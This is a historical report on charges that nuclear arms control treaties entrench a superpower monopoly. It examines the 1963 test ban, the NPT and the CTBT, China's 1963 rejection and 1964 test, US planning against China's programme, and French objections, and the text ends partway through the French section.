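# Charges of superpower nuclear monopoly, from China in 1963 to India's "nuclear apartheid" argument

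## The three treaties and the complaint against them

Since the early 1960s, governments without recognized nuclear status have complained that arms control treaties mainly protect the weapons of the countries that wrote them. This report calls that complaint the monopoly charge. China made it against the test ban of 1963, and India made it against the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Many governments that never built a weapon have agreed with them. The charge is a challenge to a treaty's legitimacy, meaning the acceptance of a rule as rightful by those it binds, as distinct from compliance out of fear or interest. A government can make the charge truthfully and still want the bomb for other reasons, so whether the charge was accurate and whether it influenced any government's decisions are separate questions, and both depend on what the treaties contain.

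### The two test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (2019) gives the full text, which extends the ban to any other place if the explosion spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. An underground test is therefore lawful if its debris stays within those borders. Any state may join, and any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. All members accept the same ban, but each of the three founders can also veto amendments, which need a majority that includes all three. The treaty has no inspection clause, and it doesn't limit how many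 weapons a member may build or where it may deploy them.

The historian Jonathan Hunt writes in *The Nuclear Club* that the founders moved all their testing underground after August 1963; France followed in 1974 and China in 1980. The underground tests were meant to continue the development of new weapons, as the physicians' disarmament group IPPNW notes in *30 years later* (2026). The same rule put a country without a bomb at a disadvantage, because it would have to start testing underground, without the atmospheric tests from which the founders had already learned. In the preamble, the three governments did promise to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time", but a treaty to that effect took another 33 years.

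The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civil, in any environment, and gives no class of members special privileges. The CTBTO, the organisation that prepares the treaty's verification, says in its *Text of the Treaty* that the aim is to stop the development of new nuclear weapons and prevent upgrades to old ones. A complete test ban hampers both the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, which specialists call vertical proliferation, and the spread of weapons to further states, which they call horizontal proliferation.

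The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not restrict existing weapons, and a state may go on producing designs it has already tested. It also allows laboratory work that stops short of an explosion. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, explained in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Any state may conduct experiments below that threshold, but they are most useful to a state with a long record of real explosions to check them against. Kimball puts the number of explosions in the testing era at more than 2,000, over half of them American.

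The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

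Those gaps prevent on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints the exchange. The treaty's monitoring stations had detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, far below the yield of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion. The head of the treaty organisation, Robert Floyd, said that the data alone could not establish their cause. Inspectors might have learned more, but the United States and China are both among the governments whose missing ratifications prevent inspections.

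### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the two test bans, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, sorts its members into classes. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

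Five countries met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which exploded its first device in October 1964. The cut-off fell eighteen months before the signing ceremony, so it was too late for any other country to qualify by the time the text was final. A country that explodes its first device after the cut-off can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons. Moving the date would require an amendment approved by every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every treaty member then sitting on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear plants.

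The duties then differ by class:

- **Article I (no transfer).** Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- **Article II (no acquisition).** Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. The promise extends to nuclear explosives for civil uses.
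- **Article III (safeguards).** Non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. These cover all such material in all their peaceful activities. Every member also agrees to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards.
- **Articles IV and V (peaceful uses).** All members keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment and knowledge. Non-nuclear-weapon states were also to receive any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that left out the cost of research.
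- **Article VI (disarmament).** Every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

Article X lets a member withdraw after giving the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and a statement of its reasons. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate on withdrawal among Iranian MPs in November 2026. Article X also provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely.

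The drafters left the five's arsenals out of the prohibitions, though no article grants the five a right to nuclear weapons. They may therefore keep making and improving weapons, and station them in allied countries as long as they keep control of them. American officials relied on this omission when West Germany worried about losing its place in NATO's nuclear plans. A declassified record of a January 1967 meeting, included in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), suggests that they wanted to reassure the German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit.

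### The charge in three parts

In its strongest form, the monopoly charge is that the nuclear powers outlawed each step once they had taken it and needed it less, so the sacrifice fell each time on whoever came later. They stopped testing in the open air when they could test underground, closed the list of nuclear-weapon states when all five were on it, and agreed to end underground tests after some 2,000 explosions. Hunt quotes Zhou Enlai, China's premier, accusing Washington, London and Moscow of plotting to "turn non-nuclear countries into their protectorates". The accusation has three parts, which are not equally strong.

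The complaint that the treaties give states unequal rights is plainly accurate about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the inequality is in the text. China and India were not the only countries to object. Papers at the National Security Archive show Italian unhappiness over "second-class status" and Brazilian anger at an "affront" to sovereignty. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles told the United Nations in May 1968 that the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which had just banned nuclear weapons from Latin America, was far better because it did not discriminate. His comparison was somewhat generous to the Latin American treaty, since its members could all accept the same rule because none of them had a bomb to give up. The complaint about unequal rights is weaker against the two test bans because, apart from the founders' veto of 1963, their rules are the same for all, so a critic has to argue from their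 effects.

The complaint about unequal inspection rests on Article III, which requires members without nuclear weapons to open their civil nuclear industry to inspectors but requires nothing similar of the nuclear-weapon states. A logical reply is that safeguards exist to detect the diversion of civil material into weapons, so they have no purpose in a state that may lawfully have weapons. But this does not remove the commercial and political burden of inspection, which some governments minded most. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in economic development. Iran raised a harsher grievance at the treaty's 2026 review conference, protesting that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without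 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Many other delegations wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had itself broken its safeguards agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets deadlines for safeguards but none for disarmament. Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states joining at the outset had to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and bring them into force within eighteen months of starting. Article VI gives no date more specific than "early". It requires members to negotiate, not to disarm, and it applies to every member, not only the nuclear-weapon states. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had contained no disarmament article at all. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whom the National Security Archive quotes, found the final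 wording so loose that it was "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously".

The superpowers described the bargain differently. On 26 April 1968, Hunt recounts, the American ambassador Arthur Goldberg told a United Nations committee that the treaty had three purposes: to halt the spread of weapons, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to spur disarmament. That afternoon the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the same committee that the main motive was to close every channel to possession of the bomb. On Goldberg's reading, the five nuclear-weapon states owe something for the restraint of everyone else and are in breach because they have disarmed slowly, whereas on Kuznetsov's they owe rather little. Since the 1995 extension, non-nuclear-weapon states can no longer use the treaty's expiry date as leverage. They still have the five-yearly review conferences, but the last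 three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed outcome. That record is weak evidence for the disarmament complaint because the disputes that prevented agreement were mainly about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran.

### The case for an unequal treaty

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seldom deny that it is unequal. They argue that every additional nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely, and that a country which renounces the bomb gains more from its neighbours doing the same than it loses by giving up the bomb itself. The American arms control agency warned in 1964 that a world of ten or even twenty nuclear powers would be one "of the greatest danger and insecurity". In the mid-1960s US intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build the bomb. By the National Security Archive's count in 2008, only five more countries had built it since the treaty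 was signed (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa had given up its weapons.

Analysts disagree about how much of this the treaty achieved. Two Norwegian analysts, Maerli and Lodgaard, think the number would have been much higher without it. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives the treaty some credit but suspects that domestic politics, especially leaders' concern for their own political survival, mattered more.

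Many weaker states found the argument persuasive. Hunt points out that small countries beside a large one, such as India's neighbours, could not win a regional arms race and so had good reason to want it stopped. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the IAEA's record, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. India, France, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did Burma, one of the neighbours Hunt lists.

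The defence is a good argument for having few nuclear powers, but a weaker one for having these five, or for having them indefinitely. It also assumes that a country without the bomb will be safe, when in fact the safety of such countries varied a great deal. Washington, London and Moscow offered a security assurance, which is a promise to help a state threatened with nuclear weapons, or not to use them against it. In identical declarations, made alongside a Security Council resolution, they vowed to act at once against nuclear attacks or threats. But H. R. Vohra, the Washington correspondent of the *Times of India*, whom Hunt quotes, divided the world under the treaty into the nuclear club, the allies it sheltered, and everyone else. He wrote that the last group had neither a treaty guarantee nor a promise of the security that the declarations and the resolution offered. An unaligned country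 with a nuclear-armed rival on its border could agree that there should be few nuclear powers and still conclude that it should not be one of the countries without the bomb.

### Motive, justification or bargaining demand

That possibility makes the monopoly charge hard to interpret. Some governments may refuse to sign or build weapons because of the inequality itself, and would have decided differently under an equal treaty. Others may use the charge to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds, such as fear of a neighbour. Still others may use it as a bargaining demand, withholding their signature until somebody offers a timetable, a technology or a guarantee. Four checks help to distinguish these cases, though none is decisive alone.

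**Did the decision to build or refuse come before the charge?** A treaty cannot have caused a weapons programme that was under way before anyone proposed the treaty. Resentment of the nuclear powers' position still could have, because a state can resent that position for years before it is written into a treaty.

At least one private record gives security, not equality, as the reason for India's opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American document recorded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's reason as "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". Such papers need careful reading because foreign diplomats wrote many of them and politicians posture in private too.

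**Did concessions change the state's conduct?** A government that was bargaining should sign, or at least soften its position, once it gets most of what it asked for. If it raises a new objection instead, the first one was probably a justification. It proves very little if a state doesn't change its position after a token concession.

If many governments shared the complaint and built no bomb, the complaint alone cannot explain why another state did, though it may have added to some other pressure. The comparison has to be with countries that could have built one. Hunt observes that most United Nations members in 1968 had little prospect of amassing enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a weapon. Malawi abstained in the June vote and never built a bomb, but that is almost no evidence of how strong a motive the complaint was. Italy is a much better test because it was an industrial country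 that resented its second-class status.

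## China's rejection of the 1963 test ban

China began its nuclear weapons programme eight years before it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Mao Zedong decided to build the weapons in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and Matsu, islands just off the Chinese coast held by the rival government on Taiwan. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), Mao knew that China could hardly neutralize American nuclear strength but believed that even a few weapons would raise the country's prestige. A second crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 1958, and the American decision to place nuclear weapons on Taiwan, strengthened his conviction.

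At first China expected Soviet help. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an agreement on what they called new technology for national defence. By China's account, Moscow promised a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one, then cancelled the agreement on 20 June 1959 to please President Eisenhower before the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, visited the United States. Moscow complained that China was publishing defence secrets and distorting the facts, but it did not deny the promise, as the State Department's *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963) points out.

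In that memorandum, American analysts doubted that the promise had ever amounted to much. Less than a month before the agreement, Moscow had proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers not put their weapons at any other state's disposal. Burr and Richelson report that when the aid stopped, the Soviets had delivered neither the sample bomb nor any key component of the plutonium complex they were helping to plan. The Soviets withdrew their specialists in the summer of 1960. China continued alone, with a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, under construction since 1958, and a test site at Lop Nur.

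In August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent Moscow proposals against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Moscow reported them to Beijing. China replied with three private memoranda, dated 3 September 1962, 20 October 1962 and 6 June 1963. In them it warned Moscow that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty "aimed at depriving the Chinese people of their right" to resist American nuclear threats, and that it would object in public if Moscow signed one. The evidence for these memoranda is China's own statement of 15 August 1963, which is not a neutral source. If this account is right, China was protesting before the negotiators met in Moscow, and it was objecting to any limit on its freedom to build nuclear weapons. Its attack on the loophole for underground tests came later.

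### The statement of 31 July and the counterproposal

The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July 1963. The next day Guo Moruo, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that "it will not be long" before somebody broke the nuclear monopoly. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) noted that no other Chinese spokesman repeated the remark. On 31 July the Chinese government formally denounced the treaty as a fraud and refused to be a party to it.

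China pointed out that the treaty did not restrict the three powers' existing weapons, the use of those weapons, or the underground tests that could improve them. It argued that a country without the bomb that signed would therefore remain behind the nuclear powers and exposed to their threats. China concluded that the treaty made nuclear war more likely while leading the public to believe that the danger had receded.

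China drew much of its evidence from earlier Soviet statements. In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told the disarmament conference in Geneva that a British and American proposal for a partial ban would give its sponsors a one-sided military advantage because it legalized underground testing. Khrushchev had made a similar objection in 1961. The treaty Moscow accepted in 1963 closely resembled the proposal Kuznetsov had rejected, and the *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, accused the Soviet leaders of a 180-degree turn. Moscow replied, without explaining the change, that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today".

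China also objected that the three powers had made the rule without it, and giving every country equal obligations would not have answered that objection. Chinese and American ambassadors met regularly in Warsaw because their governments had no diplomatic relations, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records their meeting of 7 August. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, asked how a few nuclear powers could take decisions about human destiny into their own hands, and said that no major international question could now be settled without China. President Kennedy had recently spoken of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", and Wang thought this was the tone of a "world overlord".

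On 2 August Zhou Enlai wrote to the heads of all governments with an alternative, which Peking Review (1963) printed in full. Every country, nuclear or not, would declare that it would never use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. Governments would destroy all existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and disband every establishment that researched, tested or made them. Zhou proposed to approach this goal through four first steps:

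- Governments would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil, including nuclear bases, and bring home all nuclear weapons and delivery vehicles.
- They would create nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The nuclear powers would take on obligations towards each zone.
- They would stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them.
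- They would end all nuclear tests, including those underground.

A conference of the heads of government of every country would discuss both the goal and the steps.

### Whether the offer was serious

Most governments that commented disagreed. American officials dismissed the proposal as too sweeping and unrealistic to consider seriously. Zhou's letter had no timetable and did not mention inspection. The American ambassador in Warsaw, John Cabot, told Wang that general disarmament was impossible without verification. Moscow said China had compiled the programme from old Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently been calling illusions.

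The first steps would have required much less of China than of the United States. China had no nuclear weapons to bring home and nothing like the American network of foreign bases. Ending manufacture was part of the final goal, so Chinese engineers could have kept working while American forces withdrew. Two of the first steps would still have restrained China. A complete test ban would have prevented its nuclear explosion of October 1964, and the Asian and Pacific zone included Chinese territory. But the zone also included the territory of both superpowers, which were not going to remove their weapons from it, so China ran little risk of having to accept the restraints it proposed.

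Sinha (1964), an official in India's foreign ministry, came to a harsher conclusion. His confidential paper, *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, circulated on 1 January 1964, called the July statement a tactical manoeuvre to defeat the treaty and to create a popular justification for a Chinese bomb. He added that China had not promised to renounce atomic weapons when it called for a peace zone in earlier years, and that Beijing gave the idea little publicity at home. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, so Sinha was not a sympathetic reader, but he was writing for colleagues, and the dates he lists support him. China had begun asking for such zones in 1958, when it was worried about American missiles in Japan and South Korea and its own programme was at an early stage.

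The best evidence that China wanted something from the proposal is that it pursued part of it in private. At the Warsaw meeting Wang presented a draft joint announcement in which the two governments would propose the Asian and Pacific zone together. The United States alone would also withdraw all its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. This demand was one-sided, but it reflected a concrete fear. Wang listed the nuclear-armed American units in Korea and on Taiwan, the aircraft in the Pacific, and the carriers and submarines offshore. Cabot had planned to suggest 2 October for the next meeting, but the Chinese were anxious for an earlier answer, and he and Wang agreed on 11 September. China probably did not expect anyone to accept Zhou's whole programme, but it did want American nuclear forces away from its borders.

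China later reduced its demands. By Moscow's account, the Chinese statement of 1 September 1963 asked only for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, like the existing ban on poison gas. Moscow called this a retreat, but it could equally have been an attempt to find a demand that other governments might support. China repeated the demand a year later.

### Moscow's replies

In its first reply, on 3 August, Moscow called the Chinese statement "impudent" and maintained that Soviet nuclear rockets protected every socialist country, including China. In a second reply, dated 21 August, it claimed that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust the country, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. Moscow also argued that it could not oppose nuclear weapons for West Germany while supplying them to one of its own allies.

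The longest reply appeared on 21 September, in answer to the Chinese statement of 1 September. The Soviet government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) insists that the treaty imposes "identical obligations on all the parties to it" and gives no signatory a military advantage. It objects to the word "monopoly" because the term put Soviet weapons on the same footing as American ones, whereas the Soviet arsenal, it argues, served the whole socialist camp. No other socialist country had said that it wanted a bomb, but China had just declared that it would build one even if the work took a hundred years. Moscow saw this as the reason China opposed the treaty.

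Imposing the same obligations on every country does not answer the complaint that they started from unequal positions. The same document makes two points that could not reassure a country without nuclear weapons. It says that the Soviet Union remained free to test underground if its security required it, and that Soviet strength depended on types of weapon in which the country was already ahead and which underground tests did not improve.

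The Soviet promise to protect China had a similar weakness. On 21 August Moscow had said that more socialist nuclear powers would add nothing to the common defence, "provided of course the socialist camp is regarded as a single whole". The State Department analysts read this as an implied threat to stop protecting China. A Chinese delegate at an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima had already said that Moscow could not be trusted to honour its 1950 treaty of alliance. If Moscow could withdraw its protection during a quarrel, the Chinese had some reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

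The quotation most awkward for Beijing came from Mao. According to the Soviet statement, he said in September 1958 that China "need not organise the production of such weapons", given Soviet progress and the cost. If he did say this, his government was acting otherwise. Work at Lanzhou began that year. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, a 1965 article in the *China Quarterly*, reports that the foreign minister, Chen Yi, had told German correspondents in May 1958 that China would make atomic bombs.

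### What the treaty left the three powers free to do

Standard tallies of nuclear explosions support much of China's description. By August 1963 the United States had carried out more than 300 tests, the Soviet Union about 220, Britain 23 and China none. After the treaty the United States conducted roughly 700 more, the Soviet Union about 500 and Britain about 20, all underground. Together, these three founders of the treaty exploded about twice as many devices after it as before it. China did not exaggerate when it said in October 1964 that the United States had held several dozen underground tests since the signing.

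Khrushchev had privately conceded much of this before China published its criticism. On 15 July 1963 he received Averell Harriman, Kennedy's chief negotiator, in the Kremlin. According to the American record, which Harriman sent as *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev said that there had already been enough tests to give an adequate basis for building up forces and making more weapons, so the arms race would continue. He also said that the ban would satisfy the public that nobody was still contaminating the atmosphere, which he thought "a big thing indeed".

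At the same meeting, Harriman told Khrushchev that the Americans believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. If that were true, a country without the bomb that signed the treaty would be giving up the chance to build one, while the treaty's founders kept theirs. This is very close to the Chinese charge. But the belief was mistaken, since India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, was underground.

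China described the treaty's unequal effects correctly, but its claim that the treaty restricted China was weaker, because the treaty did not bind governments that did not sign, and China did not sign. The State Department memorandum of September 1963 accepted that the ban would not slow the Chinese programme and said only that it "casts some onus on Peiping" for continuing. "Monopoly" was not quite right either, because France had the bomb and refused to join the treaty.

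### China in the American records

American records, many of them published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001), show that Kennedy and his advisers hoped to use the test ban against the Chinese programme. In January 1963 Harriman wrote to Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development", and that it could be based on a shared fear of a nuclear-armed Germany. Soon afterwards the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban. Their study of 29 April considered options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. It recommended joint measures with the Soviet Union and warned that no method, including force, was certain to work. In May Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy,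 tried to open a private discussion of China with the Soviet ambassador, who declined and complained about American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies.

William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to wonder aloud about sending an anonymous aeroplane to destroy China's nuclear plants. Bundy later dismissed such conversations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson disagree because they found that senior officials had started contingency plans for air attacks. The National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) uses another statement by Foster to suggest that officials were interested in working with Moscow to arrange an "accidental" bombing.

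In a telegram of 15 July, Kennedy told Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought the Chinese programme might be limited or prevented, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action. When Harriman asked about the People's Republic that day, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where it was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. On 18 July Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had been using non-proliferation "to hammer away at China", so far without result. On 27 July, after the treaty was initialled, Khrushchev still would not admit to being worried.

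Washington also used China as leverage in bargaining with Moscow, which was considering a separate statement about France's absence from the treaty. On 23 July, according to a note in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (1963), Harriman received orders to warn that if Moscow issued it, the United States would have to make a similar statement about China.

Harriman theorized that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty so that China would be alone in opposing it, on a subject poorer countries felt strongly about. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, told him that "all 130 countries" should join and that African pressure on China would then be extremely great. Harriman called the theory "too nebulous" to act on, but the State Department's analysts reached much the same view in September. They found that Moscow was using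 the treaty to isolate China politically, and they thought Moscow was unlikely to use force.

On 15 August the State Department publicly denied that Washington and Moscow were colluding to keep the bomb from China, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported the next day. The denial was narrowly true, since the Soviets had turned down every American approach and the alliance China alleged did not exist. But it was misleading, because American officials had spent seven months seeking such an arrangement.

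American officials were preparing for a Chinese bomb that the treaty would not prevent. On 19 July, while Harriman was still negotiating, three agencies sent out a circular on the progress of their campaign to influence world opinion about a future Chinese explosion, according to a later USIA *Message From the United States Information Agency to All Principal USIS Posts*.

### Hierarchy or a first step

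These records fit the thesis of Hunt's *The Nuclear Club*. He argues that the test ban, the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in that order, created a lasting order in nuclear affairs. He thinks this system has mostly kept civil nuclear technology from military use, but has done so by "perpetuating hierarchy among nations" and moving violence from the developed world to the developing one. It legitimized the arsenals of the five established powers and, he argues, gave them a warrant to intervene against newcomers. He sees Soviet policy on the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an attempt to run the system jointly with Washington, restrain Germany and marginalize China. In a University of Chicago thesis, Wang (2020) argues more narrowly that Kennedy's government pursued the 1963 test ban in order to use the Sino-Soviet quarrel to stifle the Chinese nuclear programme.

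The first argument in the opposing case is that the treaty cannot have been invented to stop China, even if Kennedy came to value it for that purpose, because the three powers had sought a ban for years. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that they had observed a joint pause in testing from 1958 and had been discussing a permanent ban in Geneva before Kennedy took office. Britain and the United States had also proposed limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

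The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on how to check for them. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, told Khrushchev that their governments would prefer a ban on all tests. But American scientists said they could not identify every underground disturbance without inspecting the site, and Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections. The exemption still put China at a disadvantage, but the talks show no sign that anyone designed it to hold back newcomers.

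The treaty's defenders argued mainly that it would reduce fallout. In its statement of 21 September, the Soviet government put the total yield of atmospheric tests at hundreds of millions of tons of TNT and cited scientists' estimates that each new series endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. Ending the three powers' atmospheric tests reduced that danger for everyone, including the Chinese. The Soviet government also argued that the agreement would build trust and make further steps easier, and noted that China had signed communist declarations in 1957 and 1960 calling for an end to tests as a first step. The argument about further steps proved weaker than the one about health, because many underground tests followed.

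Hunt's account describes the order that had emerged by 1968 better than the bargaining in 1963, when the parties were still arguing about inspection and Khrushchev would not discuss joint action against China. His thesis is compatible with sincere concern about fallout, since Kennedy could want both to reduce fallout and to keep China from getting the bomb, and the treaty seemed to offer partial progress toward each.

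### How other governments took the argument

Few governments followed China in refusing to sign. The Soviet government counted more than 90 signatures by 21 September, less than seven weeks after the signing ceremony. In August, Time had named only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam as having formally joined China's refusal, and France as the only Western country to stay out. India signed, as did West Germany after Rusk went to Bonn to reassure it.

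The magazine found some hesitation among China's neighbours and friends. Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia were slow to approve the treaty because they did not want to anger Beijing, and Cuba had not taken a position. Their hesitation reflected caution or bargaining rather than agreement with China's argument. The executive of the Afro-Asian Solidarity Organisation passed a resolution supporting the treaty at its meeting in Nicosia. According to Moscow, the Chinese delegates lobbied against the resolution but did not vote against it, and made a separate statement before they left.

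The signatures show that China had failed to persuade other governments to stay out, but they are weaker evidence that those governments thought the nuclear powers were behaving fairly. The treaty offered cleaner air to countries with no weapons programme, which had to give up almost nothing in return. India, Italy and Brazil all signed it and later objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Taiwan's signature on 23 August 1963 gave China a further reason to refuse. A week later, the *People's Daily* wrote that by signing, China would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap, in which other states treated Beijing and Taipei as separate countries. Moscow replied that it did not recognize Taiwan's signature and had told Washington so during the negotiations. Beijing had announced its refusal more than three weeks before Taiwan signed, so the issue, though serious for Beijing, cannot account for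 that decision.

### The explosion of October 1964

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, repeats that the test ban was a fraud meant to consolidate the monopoly of three powers. It says that American threats forced China to build the bomb, and that China would not have needed one if other governments had accepted full prohibition. It promises that China will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It also renews the call for a world summit, but proposes a more modest first step than those of 1963. The nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, would pledge not to use the weapons against each other or anyone else.

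In the statement, China says it wants to break the monopoly in order to eliminate nuclear weapons. It argues that the nuclear powers were arrogant because nobody could respond in kind: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once their opponents also had nuclear weapons, China argues, nuclear threats would lose their effect and abolition would become more likely. But any country with a nuclear-armed rival could make the same argument, including India, which now had one on its northern border.

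The claim that threats had forced China to develop nuclear weapons was partly true. Mao had decided to build them during a confrontation with the United States, which later stationed nuclear weapons on Taiwan. The secret American planning of 1963 shows that the danger of attack was real, and greater than most outsiders knew. But that planning was a response to China's weapons programme, so it cannot have been the original cause.

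China's other motive was status, which its leaders openly acknowledged. According to Sinha, Chen Yi told Japanese journalists on 28 October 1963 that, apart from the needs of defence, China wanted nuclear weapons because they were "a mark of a first-class power". Mao had thought about prestige in 1955. Resentment of a world in which only a few countries held the bomb therefore probably contributed to China's decision, but Chen's remedy was for China to join those countries. This differs from the principle in Zhou's letter that nobody should have nuclear weapons.

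The treaty seems to have changed nothing in China's nuclear programme. China had chosen its sites and begun building them years earlier, and it tested its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed. Zhou had called for an end to all tests in August 1963, but only as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. On 22 November 1964 a *People's Daily* editorial made it clear that China would not join a test ban even if it covered underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty allowed. By then China had a weapon to develop and only one test behind it, and a complete ban would have left it permanently behind the treaty's founders. It exploded a second bomb on 14 May 1965. That August, Peking Review (1965) was advertising an official pamphlet in English titled *Break the Nuclear Monopoly, Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*.

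## France and China outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 to 1992

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inequality favoured France and China. Both qualified as nuclear-weapon states, so they could have joined and kept their arsenals, but they refused until 1992. A government that attacks a rule against building weapons may only want to go on building them, as China did in 1963. After 1968, neither France nor China had that reason to attack the treaty.

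### De Gaulle and the test ban

France had tested its first bomb in February 1960, and President Charles de Gaulle used the Partial Test Ban Treaty to make his case against unequal arms control. On 29 July 1963 he told a press conference that France would not sign. Time's *Cold War* reported him saying that the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", and that France would go on acquiring the means of destruction that other powers had. He later mocked the signatures of countries that were unable to test as "a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel", according to Time's *France*.

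The Spectator's *Presidential Question Marks* paraphrased his complaint as being about a "small boss class" that contained only the United States and the Soviet Union, with Britain's force in the minor class to which France aspired.

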